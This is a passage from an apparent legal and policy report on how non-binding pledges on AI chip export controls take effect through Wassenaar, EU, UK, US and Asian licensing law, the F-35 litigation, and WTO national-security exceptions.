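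The duties may still have some effect on licensing, since officials who know that other members' governments will learn of a decision have a reason to make one they can defend. Outsiders cannot measure this effect because the notices and any discussion of them are confidential diplomatic communications, so there is no public count of how often members approve exports that others have refused.

The tiers matter more where national law gives them legal consequences. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an older guide for US exporters, explains that the United States removed very sensitive items from several licence exceptions, which let companies export without applying for a licence, but kept limited exemptions for the EU, Japan and Canada. The United States thus turned the founding text's call for "extreme vigilance" over these items into a rule that legally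 binds companies.

### The no-undercut rule in other regimes

Approving a sale that a partner has refused is known as undercutting. Two other non-binding regimes address it before the sale instead of afterwards: the Australia Group, whose 42 countries and the EU coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Missile Technology Control Regime has a similar policy.

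If one Australia Group member refuses an export application, the group's guidelines require other members to consult that member before granting an essentially identical one. Applications are essentially identical if they have the same recipient and cover either the same chemical or biological agent or equipment with the same or similar specifications. The rule does not cover refusals under catch-all controls, which restrict unlisted items based on their end use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group expects the same kind of consultation for nuclear-related dual-use items.

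Under such a rule, the Dutch authority in the example would have had to contact Japan before 15 May, while the instrument was still in the factory. Japan could have explained its refusal, perhaps with intelligence that the Dutch lacked, but it could not have vetoed the sale. The Australia Group (2026) repeated in June that participants keep sovereign control over their licensing. Its rule is therefore no more binding than Wassenaar's, but it lets participants object while they can still change the outcome.

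Wassenaar members probably accepted less because they had more trade at stake. Their list covers lasers, electronics and machine tools with large civilian markets, and a consultation can delay a sale long enough for the buyer to go elsewhere.

The EU has made consultation a legal duty for its member states. Under article 16 of Regulation 2021/821, a national authority must consult any member state that has refused an essentially identical export. The authority may still grant the licence, but it must explain why.

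### Russia and the consensus rule

Russia has used the consensus rule to block additions to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Because the plenary's deliberations are confidential, this account comes mostly from governments opposed to Russia and from lawyers who follow them. The European Commission likewise wrote, in the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), that the regimes had made few changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia".

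Members still make some changes to the control list. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the Japanese chair reported that members had "updated and improved" the list. But many of the recent changes from the regimes loosen controls, as the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* shows. For example, rechargeable battery cells now need a licence above 500 watt-hours per kilogram instead of 350, and the general power limit for one common type of industrial laser has doubled. Russia has little reason to object to such changes, because they make other countries' goods easier to buy.

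In the same round, the Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, tightened its control on machines that build DNA. Exporting one now requires a licence if it can make chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. This shows that a group that decides by consensus can still tighten controls when its members want to, though one example does not prove that Russia's absence was the reason.

Russia's membership also weakens the exchange of information. Denial notices cover only exports to non-members, so when Japan refuses a sale to a Russian company, the arrangement does not require it to tell anyone. Russia is entitled to the notices about buyers in non-member countries, including the names of Chinese buyers of sensitive items. The Initial Elements have no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and doing either would require consensus.

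### Matching controls outside the arrangement

Several governments responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own. Hogan Lovells lists France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the EU states with national lists of emerging technologies. The United States added controls on quantum computers and other advanced items in September 2024 and waived its new licence requirement for destinations whose governments had adopted equivalent controls. The waiver gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the US controls.

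National lists leave gaps. More than half of the EU's member states had extra controls by 2025, and WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the Commission fears "forum shopping", where a company whose own country controls an item could move it to a member state that does not and export it from there. EU law offers a partial remedy. The Commission publishes the national lists together, most recently in July 2026, and each member state can then choose whether to require licences for items on other states' lists, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

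The Commission wanted a single list, but it says it has no power to adopt EU-wide export controls independently of the international regimes, except on surveillance technology. Article 17 of Regulation 2021/821 allows it to amend the list in line with the "obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted under those regimes.

On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as enough, though it acknowledged in its memorandum that some of the commitments were not yet on the Wassenaar list. In September it adopted a new Annex I with EU-only entries, whose numbers have a 5 after the letter, such as 3A501. These entries took effect in November. After the member states accepted more commitments in April 2026, the Commission added more entries, which have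 been in force since 20 November 2026.

An exporter could argue that a state does not accept a commitment "as a member" of an arrangement that has not adopted it. The argument has some force, because article 17 ties the Commission to the regimes to keep it from making export policy alone. But all the member states had agreed to these controls, and neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped them.

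The commitments of May 2025 are an encouraging precedent for the AI pledges. They were not a treaty, but the Commission would have had no power to act without them, and they are now part of a regulation that binds every exporter in the EU. National authorities still decide each licence application.

The controls have also spread beyond the EU. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual use export control lists* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom amended its own dual-use list with effect from 16 December 2025, and EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes the new UK entries as similar to the EU-only ones. Russia's obstruction has also worked against it, because EU sanctions ban sales to Russia of anything in Annex I, which now includes the EU-only entries.

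Wassenaar's reporting duties apply only to items on the Wassenaar list, so they do not cover these parallel controls. If Japan refuses to export a chip that appears only on national lists, the arrangement does not require it to notify the Netherlands, though the two governments may agree privately to tell each other.

### Which AI chips and chipmaking tools are on the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar list has no entry that controls AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). The EU-only entry 3A501 covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) sets out the same TPP calculation that the United States uses. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it has been on the EU list since November 2025.

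The 2026 update to the EU list added data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density, in TPP per square millimetre of logic die, is at least 5.92. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. It was already above the US threshold of 4,800, but the EU list did not cover it until this update. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,500 and a density of 5 would still be on the US list but not the EU one.

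Wassenaar's control list covers powerful computers, based on a measure called adjusted peak performance. This measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientific simulations often need, whereas AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A large AI server may still be covered because its chips can also do 64-bit arithmetic. But a maker could avoid this control with a chip that did only low-precision arithmetic, however good it was at training AI models.

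Coverage is better for chipmaking tools. The Wassenaar entry for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, includes any that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. That covers the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that only ASML makes. A machine using longer wavelengths is covered if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to this formula:

smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

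Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and K is a constant that the list fixes. ASML's immersion machines, one generation behind EUV, use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35, which gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres, so the machines are not controlled. The EU-only entry sets K at 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres for the same machines, so they need a licence if they can also align one layer on another to within 1.5 nanometres.

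The Netherlands had already controlled the better immersion machines under national rules since September 2023. The United States extended its own controls to older ASML models the following month without waiting for agreement, WorldECR reports. Other important items are divided as follows:

| Item | On the Wassenaar list? | On the EU list? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Yes | Yes |
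| Blanks for EUV masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern | Yes | Yes |
| Immersion machines with the alignment accuracy above | No | Since November 2025 |
| Protective films for EUV masks | No | Since November 2025 |
| Several advanced etching and deposition tools | No | Since November 2025 |
| Chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more | No | Since November 2025 |
| Data-centre chips in the lower TPP band | No | Since November 2026 |
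| Inspection tools for EUV masks | No | Since November 2026 |

The December 2025 plenary did not change this division. The EU's November 2026 update incorporated changes from regime lists dated between September 2025 and April 2026, and the AI chips remained among the EU-only entries. No results of a December 2026 plenary appear to be public. If members agreed on a chip entry there, the EU would normally copy it in late 2027. European exporters of the most powerful chips already need a licence, so little would change for them, but their governments would have to start sending denial notices.

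## How a pledge reaches a national licensing decision

Governments have four main ways of bringing a pledge into their licensing decisions:

- They can copy the agreed items into the national control list, as Wassenaar members do.
- They can pass a law that tells officials to consider the country's international commitments in each case. Officials must then think about a pledge, though they need not follow it.
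- They can publish licensing criteria that promise to refuse sales inconsistent with those commitments. In some countries a court can hold the government to such criteria.
- They can leave the matter to a minister, who may act on the pledge in a general policy or a single case and may later change course.

None of these routes adds anything to the pledge, so a law requiring officials to consider the Pax Silica Declaration would give them little reason to refuse a license for the 125 servers in the earlier example.

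### The United States

US law allows BIS to act on almost any pledge but doesn't require it to. In its statement of policy, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists carrying out "obligations and commitments" under international agreements and arrangements as one purpose of export controls. "Commitments" and "arrangements" both cover pledges. Congress also stated that the United States should coordinate its controls with the multilateral regimes, because controls work best when many countries apply them.

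This policy statement helps an official who wants to refuse a licence. If the State Department objected to the sale of the 125 servers because of a pledge, it could not rely on the pledge alone. Its recommendation would need a statutory basis, for which it could cite the policy statement, and a regulatory basis, such as the licensing policy for that type of chip.

The Act also allows controls to start in the United States. When US agencies identify an emerging technology that they think needs control, the State Department must propose that the relevant regime control it too. If the regime has not accepted the proposal within three years, the agencies may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control without the regime.

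*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that BIS has more tools for implementing a pledge than its counterparts in allied countries. BIS has a control list and end-use controls, and it can also forbid US citizens to support certain work abroad even when no US product is involved. It keeps the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that nobody may supply without a licence. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026. If the United States and its partners agreed on a list of hostile buyers, BIS could therefore give the list legal force quickly.

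Most licensing decisions never reach a judge. People harmed by a US agency's decision can usually ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from that review. A challenger can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its statutory powers, though both are much harder to prove. Changji Esquel, a Xinjiang textile company, made the statutory argument after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the claim would probably fail because the company had not shown the extreme error such a claim requires.

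A company that lost a sale to a US rival and blamed BIS for ignoring the San Francisco Declaration would have an even weaker case. The Act does not require BIS to follow such a pledge, so BIS would not exceed its powers by ignoring it.

### The European Union and the Netherlands

EU law does oblige officials to consider some pledges. Under article 15 of Regulation 2021/821, a national authority deciding on a licence for a dual-use item must take into account all relevant considerations, including:

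- the international obligations and commitments of the EU and its member states, in particular those they accepted as members of export control regimes or by ratifying treaties;
- their obligations under sanctions;
- national foreign and security policy, including matters covered by the EU's Common Position on arms exports;
- the intended end use and the risk that the buyer will divert the goods.

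The Wassenaar Arrangement clearly counts under the first heading, although it is non-binding. Whether Pax Silica counts is less clear. The words "in particular" suggest that the regimes and treaties are only examples, and the EU and several of its members have signed the declaration. But the Commission told member governments that joining was without prejudice to this regulation. This may not matter, because an authority can treat a pledge as part of its country's foreign policy even if it is not a "commitment". Either way, the authority must consider the pledge but need not follow it.

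Member states can also use Article 9 to control items outside the EU list for reasons of public security or human rights. CSIS notes that the Netherlands relied on it in June 2023 when it issued its regulation on advanced chipmaking machines. The regulation gave legal effect to the understanding with the United States and Japan by imposing a licence requirement on ASML. No court could have enforced the understanding itself, and the three governments have not published its text.

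Article 9 allows a government to control an item only for reasons of public security or human rights. An ally's request is not enough, so the Dutch government had to justify the controls on the grounds of its own security.

It also took months to turn the understanding into law, and buyers stocked up before the controls took effect. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese controls began only in July and the Dutch controls in September. According to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

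A pledge to keep technology from hostile actors is harder to put into EU law than a pledge about particular machines, because the export controls of the EU and its member states have no equivalent of the US Entity List. They must use sanctions to restrict a named company. This matters mainly for goods that are not on a control list, since the authority can refuse a licence for a controlled chip because of who the buyer is.

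Specialists have disagreed about how much allied governments can do outside the multilateral export control regimes. In *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, Wolf and Weinstein wrote in June 2023 that, with rare exceptions, allied laws allowed little more than controls on items the regimes identify. The Netherlands issued its regulation the same month, and CSIS later concluded that allies generally can control advanced chips and chipmaking tools on their own. Wolf and Weinstein's view holds up better for controls on named buyers and particular uses. Allied laws on end use mostly cover only weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes, whereas BIS has restricted supplies for advanced chip production in China since 2022.

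### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relies more on published criteria. Section 9 of the Export Control Act 2002 requires the responsible minister, now the business secretary, to issue guidance on licensing, and anyone who decides on a licence must have regard to it. The current guidance, the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, dates from December 2021. The High Court judgment *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025) sets out its main provisions.

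Under Criterion One, the UK government undertakes to respect its "international obligations and relevant commitments" and to refuse a licence if the sale would be inconsistent with any of them. The examples given include the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group alongside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty. They also include "other relevant commitments regarding the application of strategic export controls", which could cover the AI declarations. On paper, this is much firmer than article 15 of the EU regulation, under which governments only have to consider their commitments.

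In practice, the promise's effect depends on what the underlying commitments require. Neither Wassenaar members nor the San Francisco signatories have promised to refuse anyone a licence, so a sale will rarely be inconsistent with either text. The government also left itself room to depart from the criteria, which it issued without prejudice to "specific measures" that it might announce to Parliament for specific cases.

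Under section 5 of the Act, ministers may impose a new control to give effect to an "international obligation", which covers a treaty but not a pledge. They may also control goods whose export could have certain harmful consequences, such as damage to national security. AI chips easily meet that second test, so the government could put an agreed chip threshold into law without a treaty.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

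In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held that a pledge could not justify an export refusal that the statute did not allow. Japan's trade ministry had blocked some exhibits for a Japanese industrial fair in Beijing and Shanghai because they were on the list of CoCom, the Cold War export control committee. The foreign trade law of 1949 then allowed export restrictions for economic reasons, and the court found that Japan's membership of CoCom did not give the ministry wider powers. The organisers still failed to win damages, because the court did not find the officials negligent.

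Japan amended what is now the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act in 1987, after Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The Act lets the government require licences to protect international peace and security. Japan used it in 2023 to control 23 types of chipmaking equipment. It did not apply a presumption of denial to this equipment, according to a Reuters report cited by CSIS, whereas the United States generally did for comparable sales to China. Two governments can therefore implement the same understanding and control much the same equipment, but reach opposite decisions on the same buyer.

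Allies' export controls also tend to cover only goods leaving their own territory, because no ally has a real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis that found Japanese firms responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. If Japan carries out a pledge only by controlling exports from Japan, firms could avoid those controls in the same way.

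South Korea's Foreign Trade Act bases its list of strategic items largely on the multilateral regimes. The government has also used its industrial technology law to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, even without a direct link to weapons. US law can also apply directly to South Korean products. In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to some high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea, the fast memory that AI chips use. CSIS notes that South Korea might gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls, and this gives the government a reason to legislate regardless of its pledges.

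Taiwan cannot join the Wassenaar Arrangement because of its disputed status, but it copies the regimes' controls into its own list. Under its Foreign Trade Act, one purpose of controlling high technology is international cooperation. CSIS found early in 2025 that no ally had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies on a list of restricted buyers, but that June Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its own.

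### How the EU's arms-export code became law

The EU's rules on arms exports began as a pledge. In 1991 and 1992 its members' leaders agreed on eight criteria for judging arms sales, such as respect for human rights in the buyer's country. In June 1998 the governments built these into a Code of Conduct on Arms Exports, which was politically but not legally binding. They promised to send each other denial notices and to follow a no-undercut rule, like the Australia Group's, that covered refusals in the previous three years. They also agreed to report every year on how they applied the code, which later gave researchers material for studying its effect.

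While working under the code, the governments and their officials produced much of what a binding law would need. In 2000 the governments agreed on a common list of military equipment, and their officials later wrote a shared guide to interpreting the criteria. By mid-2005 the officials had settled the text of a legally binding replacement for the code. The governments took more than three years to adopt it, by most accounts mainly because they disagreed over whether to lift the EU's arms embargo on China.

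EU governments adopted Common Position 2008/944 on 8 December 2008. A common position is a foreign-policy act that the EU treaties require member states to follow in their national policies. The eight criteria remained, but governments now had a legal duty to assess every licence application against them. Negotiators also added a new duty to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods to commit serious violations of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

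The first criterion requires a member state to refuse an arms sale that would be inconsistent with its commitments under the Wassenaar Arrangement and several other regimes. Those commitments are not legally binding in themselves, but EU law obliges a government to respect them when it licenses military goods.

Even so, the Common Position left the final decision on each sale to the national government. The EU's Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction over foreign policy, so anyone who wanted a judge to apply the criteria would have to go to a national court.

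The United Kingdom put the code's criteria into its own guidance in 2000 and kept most of their substance after leaving the EU. So when the war in Gaza began in 2023, Britain and the Netherlands applied nearly the same clear-risk test to arms sales. The test was binding law in the Netherlands but government policy in Britain, and litigation over the F-35 combat aircraft soon reached courts in both countries.

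This history suggests that a pledge can become law without being rewritten from scratch if it already describes when a government should refuse a licence. The 1998 code did, so the negotiators could keep its criteria and change its legal form. The San Francisco signatories would first have to write such criteria.

### The F-35 case in England

Eight partner countries, led by the United States, build and maintain the F-35 and sell it to others, including Israel. British companies are the only source of many of its critical parts, including ejection seats. Their spare parts go into a global pool that Israel may draw from.

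On 2 September 2024 the business secretary suspended licences for items that Israel might use in military operations in Gaza. The foreign secretary had advised him that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law, and that there was a clear risk it might use British equipment in serious violations. Under Criterion Two of the licensing criteria, the government does not grant licences when there is such a risk. The business secretary exempted F-35 components from the suspension unless they could be identified as going to Israel. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged this exemption.

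The government's security argument concerned its partners more than Israel. The Defence Secretary advised that Britain could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, which would weaken NATO's defences and undermine American confidence in Britain.

Al-Haq relied on the Geneva Conventions, the Genocide Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty. These treaties bind the United Kingdom internationally, but Parliament had not made the relevant provisions part of national law. An English court may interpret such a treaty only if it must do so to decide a question of English law, a requirement lawyers call a "domestic foothold". Al-Haq argued that Criterion One provided this foothold because it contained the government's promise to respect its international obligations.

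The best precedents for this challenge were cases about human trafficking. The government had issued guidance on trafficking victims that was meant to comply with a European convention, and judges had been willing to check whether it did. Males and Steyn accepted that these cases strongly supported a general principle that a court may hold a policy unlawful if it expressly aims to comply with an international obligation and fails to do so. But they would not simply carry that principle over from cases about trafficked individuals to one about national defence.

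On 30 June 2025 the judges refused Al-Haq permission to bring the claim. The business secretary had announced an exception to the criteria for F-35 parts, so the claim could not rest on Criterion One. The decision to stay in a vital defence programme also belonged to ministers, who answer to Parliament. Even if the criteria had applied, the judges would have asked only whether the government's view of international law was tenable, and they thought it was.

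Al-Haq also pointed out that the business secretary had described the exception as consistent with international law. The judges held that a court cannot check whether such a statement is correct just because a minister has made it. They relied on a 2008 judgment by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, about a halted corruption investigation into an arms company. In that case Lord Bingham warned that officials might stop trying to follow international law if courts could overturn their decisions for misunderstanding it. The same concern applies to pledges, because ministers would have less reason to mention one in a licensing decision if doing so exposed the decision to challenge.

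Al-Haq had one argument under English law that did not depend on a treaty. A public authority must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it. Males and Steyn examined the government's reason and accepted it, deferring heavily to ministers because the subject was national security.

Three Court of Appeal judges refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025, according to the court's press summary, *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025). The High Court had concluded that the minister had set the criteria aside. In the full judgment, the Court of Appeal treated that conclusion as a finding of fact and saw no reason to overturn it. The first ground of appeal failed for that reason, so the judges did not need to decide whether a court could enforce Criterion One in an ordinary licensing case.

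The F-35 partners' memorandum of understanding limited the British government's choices more than the treaties did. British governments generally use such memoranda for texts they do not intend as treaties. A defence official testified that any change to who receives the parts would need consensus among the partners. Britain could therefore stop its parts from reaching Israel only by suspending all its exports to the programme. Whatever the memorandum's legal status, acting alone would have had serious consequences for the government, and no signatory of the AI declarations yet faces similar ones.

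### The F-35 case in the Netherlands

The Netherlands hosts a regional warehouse for US-owned F-35 parts. A permanent licence from 2016 allowed the parts to be exported to Israel and other countries. After the war in Gaza began, the responsible minister reassessed the licence and decided to let the exports continue. Oxfam Novib, a Dutch aid organisation, and two other groups then sued the state.

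A judge initially rejected their claim, but on 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the state to stop all exports of F-35 parts to Israel within seven days. The court found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft to commit serious violations of international humanitarian law, according to *Re Gaza*, an account by the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. The government changed the licence to comply, but appealed. The Dutch government (2025) told parliament that it appealed because foreign policy is for the state to decide. It also argued that a ban would be pointless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway, according to Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license to export F-35 fighter*.

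The order covered only parts whose final destination was Israel. Campaigners went back to court over parts that might reach Israel through other countries. According to a later Dutch government statement to parliament, a district court confirmed in July 2024 that exports for the wider F-35 programme could continue.

In its final judgment of 3 October 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) relied on a national decree that forbids the minister to license military goods when doing so would conflict with international obligations. Those obligations came from the Arms Trade Treaty and the Common Position, which both have effect in Dutch law. The court held that the minister had no duty to reopen the licence when circumstances changed, but once he chose to do so, he had to apply the binding criteria. If he found a clear risk of serious violations, he could no longer allow the exports.

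The Supreme Court also accepted part of the state's security argument. It held that judges must review decisions on security and foreign policy with great restraint, so the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself. The Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's order and told the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks, using the clear-risk test. The claimants could then challenge the outcome in court.

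So the security argument affected who made the assessment, but it did not allow the minister to ignore the result. The Dutch government likewise concluded in its letter to parliament that when it voluntarily reassesses a licence, it may consider only the tests in the treaty and the Common Position, not wider foreign-policy interests. British ministers had been able to weigh those interests against the clear risk because their criteria were policy.

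TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling* reports that the Dutch government said on the day of the judgment that resuming exports would be unreasonable in the circumstances. The formal decision followed in November. Ministers explained in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), that Israel and Hamas had agreed a ceasefire a week after the judgment and that one month was too short to judge whether it would last. They kept Israel excluded from the general licence and promised another reassessment within six months. They added that the F-35 was crucial to Dutch and allied security and that the Netherlands would stay in the programme. In May 2026 the government reassessed the exports again, kept the exclusion and set a further review within six months.

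Dutch lawyers have criticised the judgment. Their objections in Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) include that the judges made questionable statements about how to interpret treaties and paid too little attention to the purpose of the rules. The lack of a duty to reassess also gives ministers an incentive to leave licences alone, because they must apply the binding criteria only if they reopen one. A similar rule for chips would leave old licences in place even when a partner had new evidence about a buyer.

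Despite the legal differences, Britain and the Netherlands ended up with similar restrictions. Both stopped supplying Israel directly but kept supplying the wider programme. Males and Steyn noted that the Dutch appeared to restrict indirect exports no more than Britain did.

### What the F-35 cases imply for a pledge on chips

A claimant who tried to stop a chip sale by citing the AI declarations would have much less to work with:

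| | Dutch F-35 case | English F-35 case | AI declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the test for refusal | Arms Trade Treaty and Common Position, through a national decree | Published licensing criteria | None |
| Legal status | Binding | Policy that ministers may depart from for good reason | Non-binding |
| When to refuse | Clear risk of serious violations | Clear risk of serious violations | Not stated |
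| Main interests at stake | Civilians in war, among others | Civilians in war, among others | The signatories' own security and economies |

In England, the claimant would have the best chance against an ordinary licence. If the British licensing authority approved the 125 servers for the Chinese operator and said that it had applied the criteria, the claimant would not face the announced exception that was the main obstacle in Al-Haq. The claimant could argue that the San Francisco Declaration is a relevant commitment under Criterion One and that officials had misread it. Males and Steyn left some room for this, because they accepted that licensing even military goods might not always involve vital national interests. But a judge who got that far might still ask only whether the government's reading was tenable, and a reading that allows the sale is easy to defend because the declaration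 contains no duty to refuse.

The Dutch judgment is of limited help to a claimant because the decree in that case concerns military goods and international obligations. AI chips are dual-use items, so their licences fall under article 15 of the EU regulation, which covers commitments but only requires authorities to take them into account. If an authority had ignored a relevant pledge, a judge might order it to decide again, but the authority could then consider the pledge and grant the same licence.

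The claimant would also struggle to show that the pledge was meant to protect them. The summary published by the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2025), the office of the Supreme Court's legal advisers, indicates that the Dutch case was a tort claim. In Dutch tort law, a person can rely on a rule only if it is meant to protect the kind of interest that was harmed. The Supreme Court found that the arms-export rules are partly meant to protect individual civilians. The AI declarations are meant to protect the signatories' national and economic security, so a rival chipmaker or a campaign group could hardly claim that governments wrote them for its benefit.

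A pledge is more useful to a government defending a refusal. If the Dutch authority refused to license the servers because its partners had agreed to keep such chips from the operator, and the exporter sued, the authority could cite article 15. Judges who review security decisions with great restraint would probably accept the refusal, although an exporter who lost an existing licence might have a separate claim for compensation. This defence works only if the statute allows refusals for the purpose the pledge serves, as the Tokyo judgment of 1969 shows. US, EU, British and Japanese law all now allow export controls for security reasons, so courts there are more likely to protect a government that keeps a pledge on chips than to stop one that breaks it.

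## Exceptions for national security and commerce

A government can cite national security to block chip exports that trade law would otherwise require it to allow. It can also cite security, or commercial interest, to allow exports that a pledge discourages. It may have to defend blocking exports under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on trade in goods that binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), but it rarely has to defend allowing them, because most pledges leave that decision to each government.

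### Export licences under the GATT

Article XI of the GATT forbids WTO members from restricting exports to one another except through duties, taxes or other charges, and it explicitly covers export licences. Under Article I, a member that gives one country a trade advantage must give it to every other member. China has been a member since 2001. If BIS requires a licence for the 125 servers because they are going to China, but not for the same servers going to Japan, the United States appears to breach both articles.

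Article XXI excuses some breaches. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, a law-school casebook, reprint its text. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action:

- relates to nuclear materials;
- relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
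- occurs in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

A separate paragraph, XXI(c), covers action that a member takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter.

Governments disagree about how much of the clause the words "which it considers" apply to. If they apply to all of it, each member decides for itself whether an emergency exists, and the exception has no real limit. The United States reads the clause this way. A spokesperson for the Office of the US Trade Representative said that the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO cannot review questions of national security (USTR 2022).

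### How a WTO panel tested Russia's defence

No WTO panel had interpreted Article XXI until Ukraine challenged Russian transit restrictions. From 2016 Russia made lorries and trains carrying goods from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, and it banned some goods altogether. Russia replied that the panel had no power to judge a security measure, and the United States supported it as a third party. The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), rejected that argument and set out a test with five parts:

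1. **Was there a war or an emergency?** The panel decides this for itself. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
2. **Did the state act during it?** This is also a question of fact.
3. **Which essential security interests were at stake?** The state defines them, but in good faith. It must explain them in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict.
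4. **Could the measures plausibly protect those interests?** The panel asks only whether they are too remote from the emergency for that to be believable.
5. **Were the measures necessary?** The state decides.

The panel found that Russia met the test for the national security exception. The UN General Assembly had recognised the situation in Ukraine as involving armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions. Russia had mostly hinted at its security interests, but the panel accepted this because the emergency was so close to war.

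The hardest question for chip controls is whether an emergency exists. The panel held that political or economic conflict, however serious, does not count as one unless it gives rise to defence interests or threatens public order.

The panel also found that American negotiators had once rejected the present American view that each country may apply the exception as it pleases. The US delegation debated the idea in 1947 and voted against it because members feared that other countries would abuse the exception. One of its delegates then told the other governments that an exception for any measure related to security "would permit anything under the sun".

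### Later rulings and the missing appeal court

In 2020 a panel applied the same test to Saudi Arabia, which had cut all ties with Qatar. The panel accepted that the break was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers for security reasons. But it found no plausible link between security and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate service that copied the broadcaster's programmes. A state can therefore fail the plausibility requirement, even though it is lenient.

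The United States lost five cases in December 2022. Four concerned its tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which it had justified on security grounds. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows trade negotiations, reports that the panels in these cases found no war or emergency. Kobayashi writes in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* that the panel in the case brought by China required a situation at least as grave as war. The fifth panel rejected a US rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". It accepted that relations had worsened, but not that they had come close to breaking down.

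Kim (2025), writing mainly about US chip subsidies, reads the panels as confining the emergency exception to war or a complete severance of relations. That reading is slightly too narrow, because the Russia panel also included heightened tension and did not require all trade across the Ukrainian border to have stopped. Even so, relations between the United States and China would be hard to fit under any of these standards. In November 2026 their presidents met for the third time that year, and the two countries have been negotiating to lower tariffs on each other's goods.

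The United States has faced few consequences for losing. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, stopped working in December 2019 because Washington had refused to approve new members, as CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* explains. The United States appealed the steel rulings anyway. According to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, this put the disputes on hold indefinitely, and Washington did not have to change its tariffs.

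Not all of America's partners can block a World Trade Organization ruling by appealing it to the defunct Appellate Body. China, the EU and Japan belong to a substitute appeal system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which the United States has not joined. If the Netherlands or Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines after an understanding with Washington, China could in principle obtain a final ruling against them. A pledge can therefore carry more legal risk for a partner than for the United States.

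### China's complaint against the chip controls

China began its case, known as DS615, on 12 December 2022, two months after BIS introduced the chip controls. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists claims under GATT Articles I and XI and under Article X, which requires governments to publish trade rules and apply them fairly. China also cites the WTO agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. USTR lists the case as pending, with no panel listed. Jaffe (2026) observes that such complaints are rare. South Korea brought one in 2019 over Japan's controls on chipmaking chemicals, but withdrew it in 2023 as relations improved.

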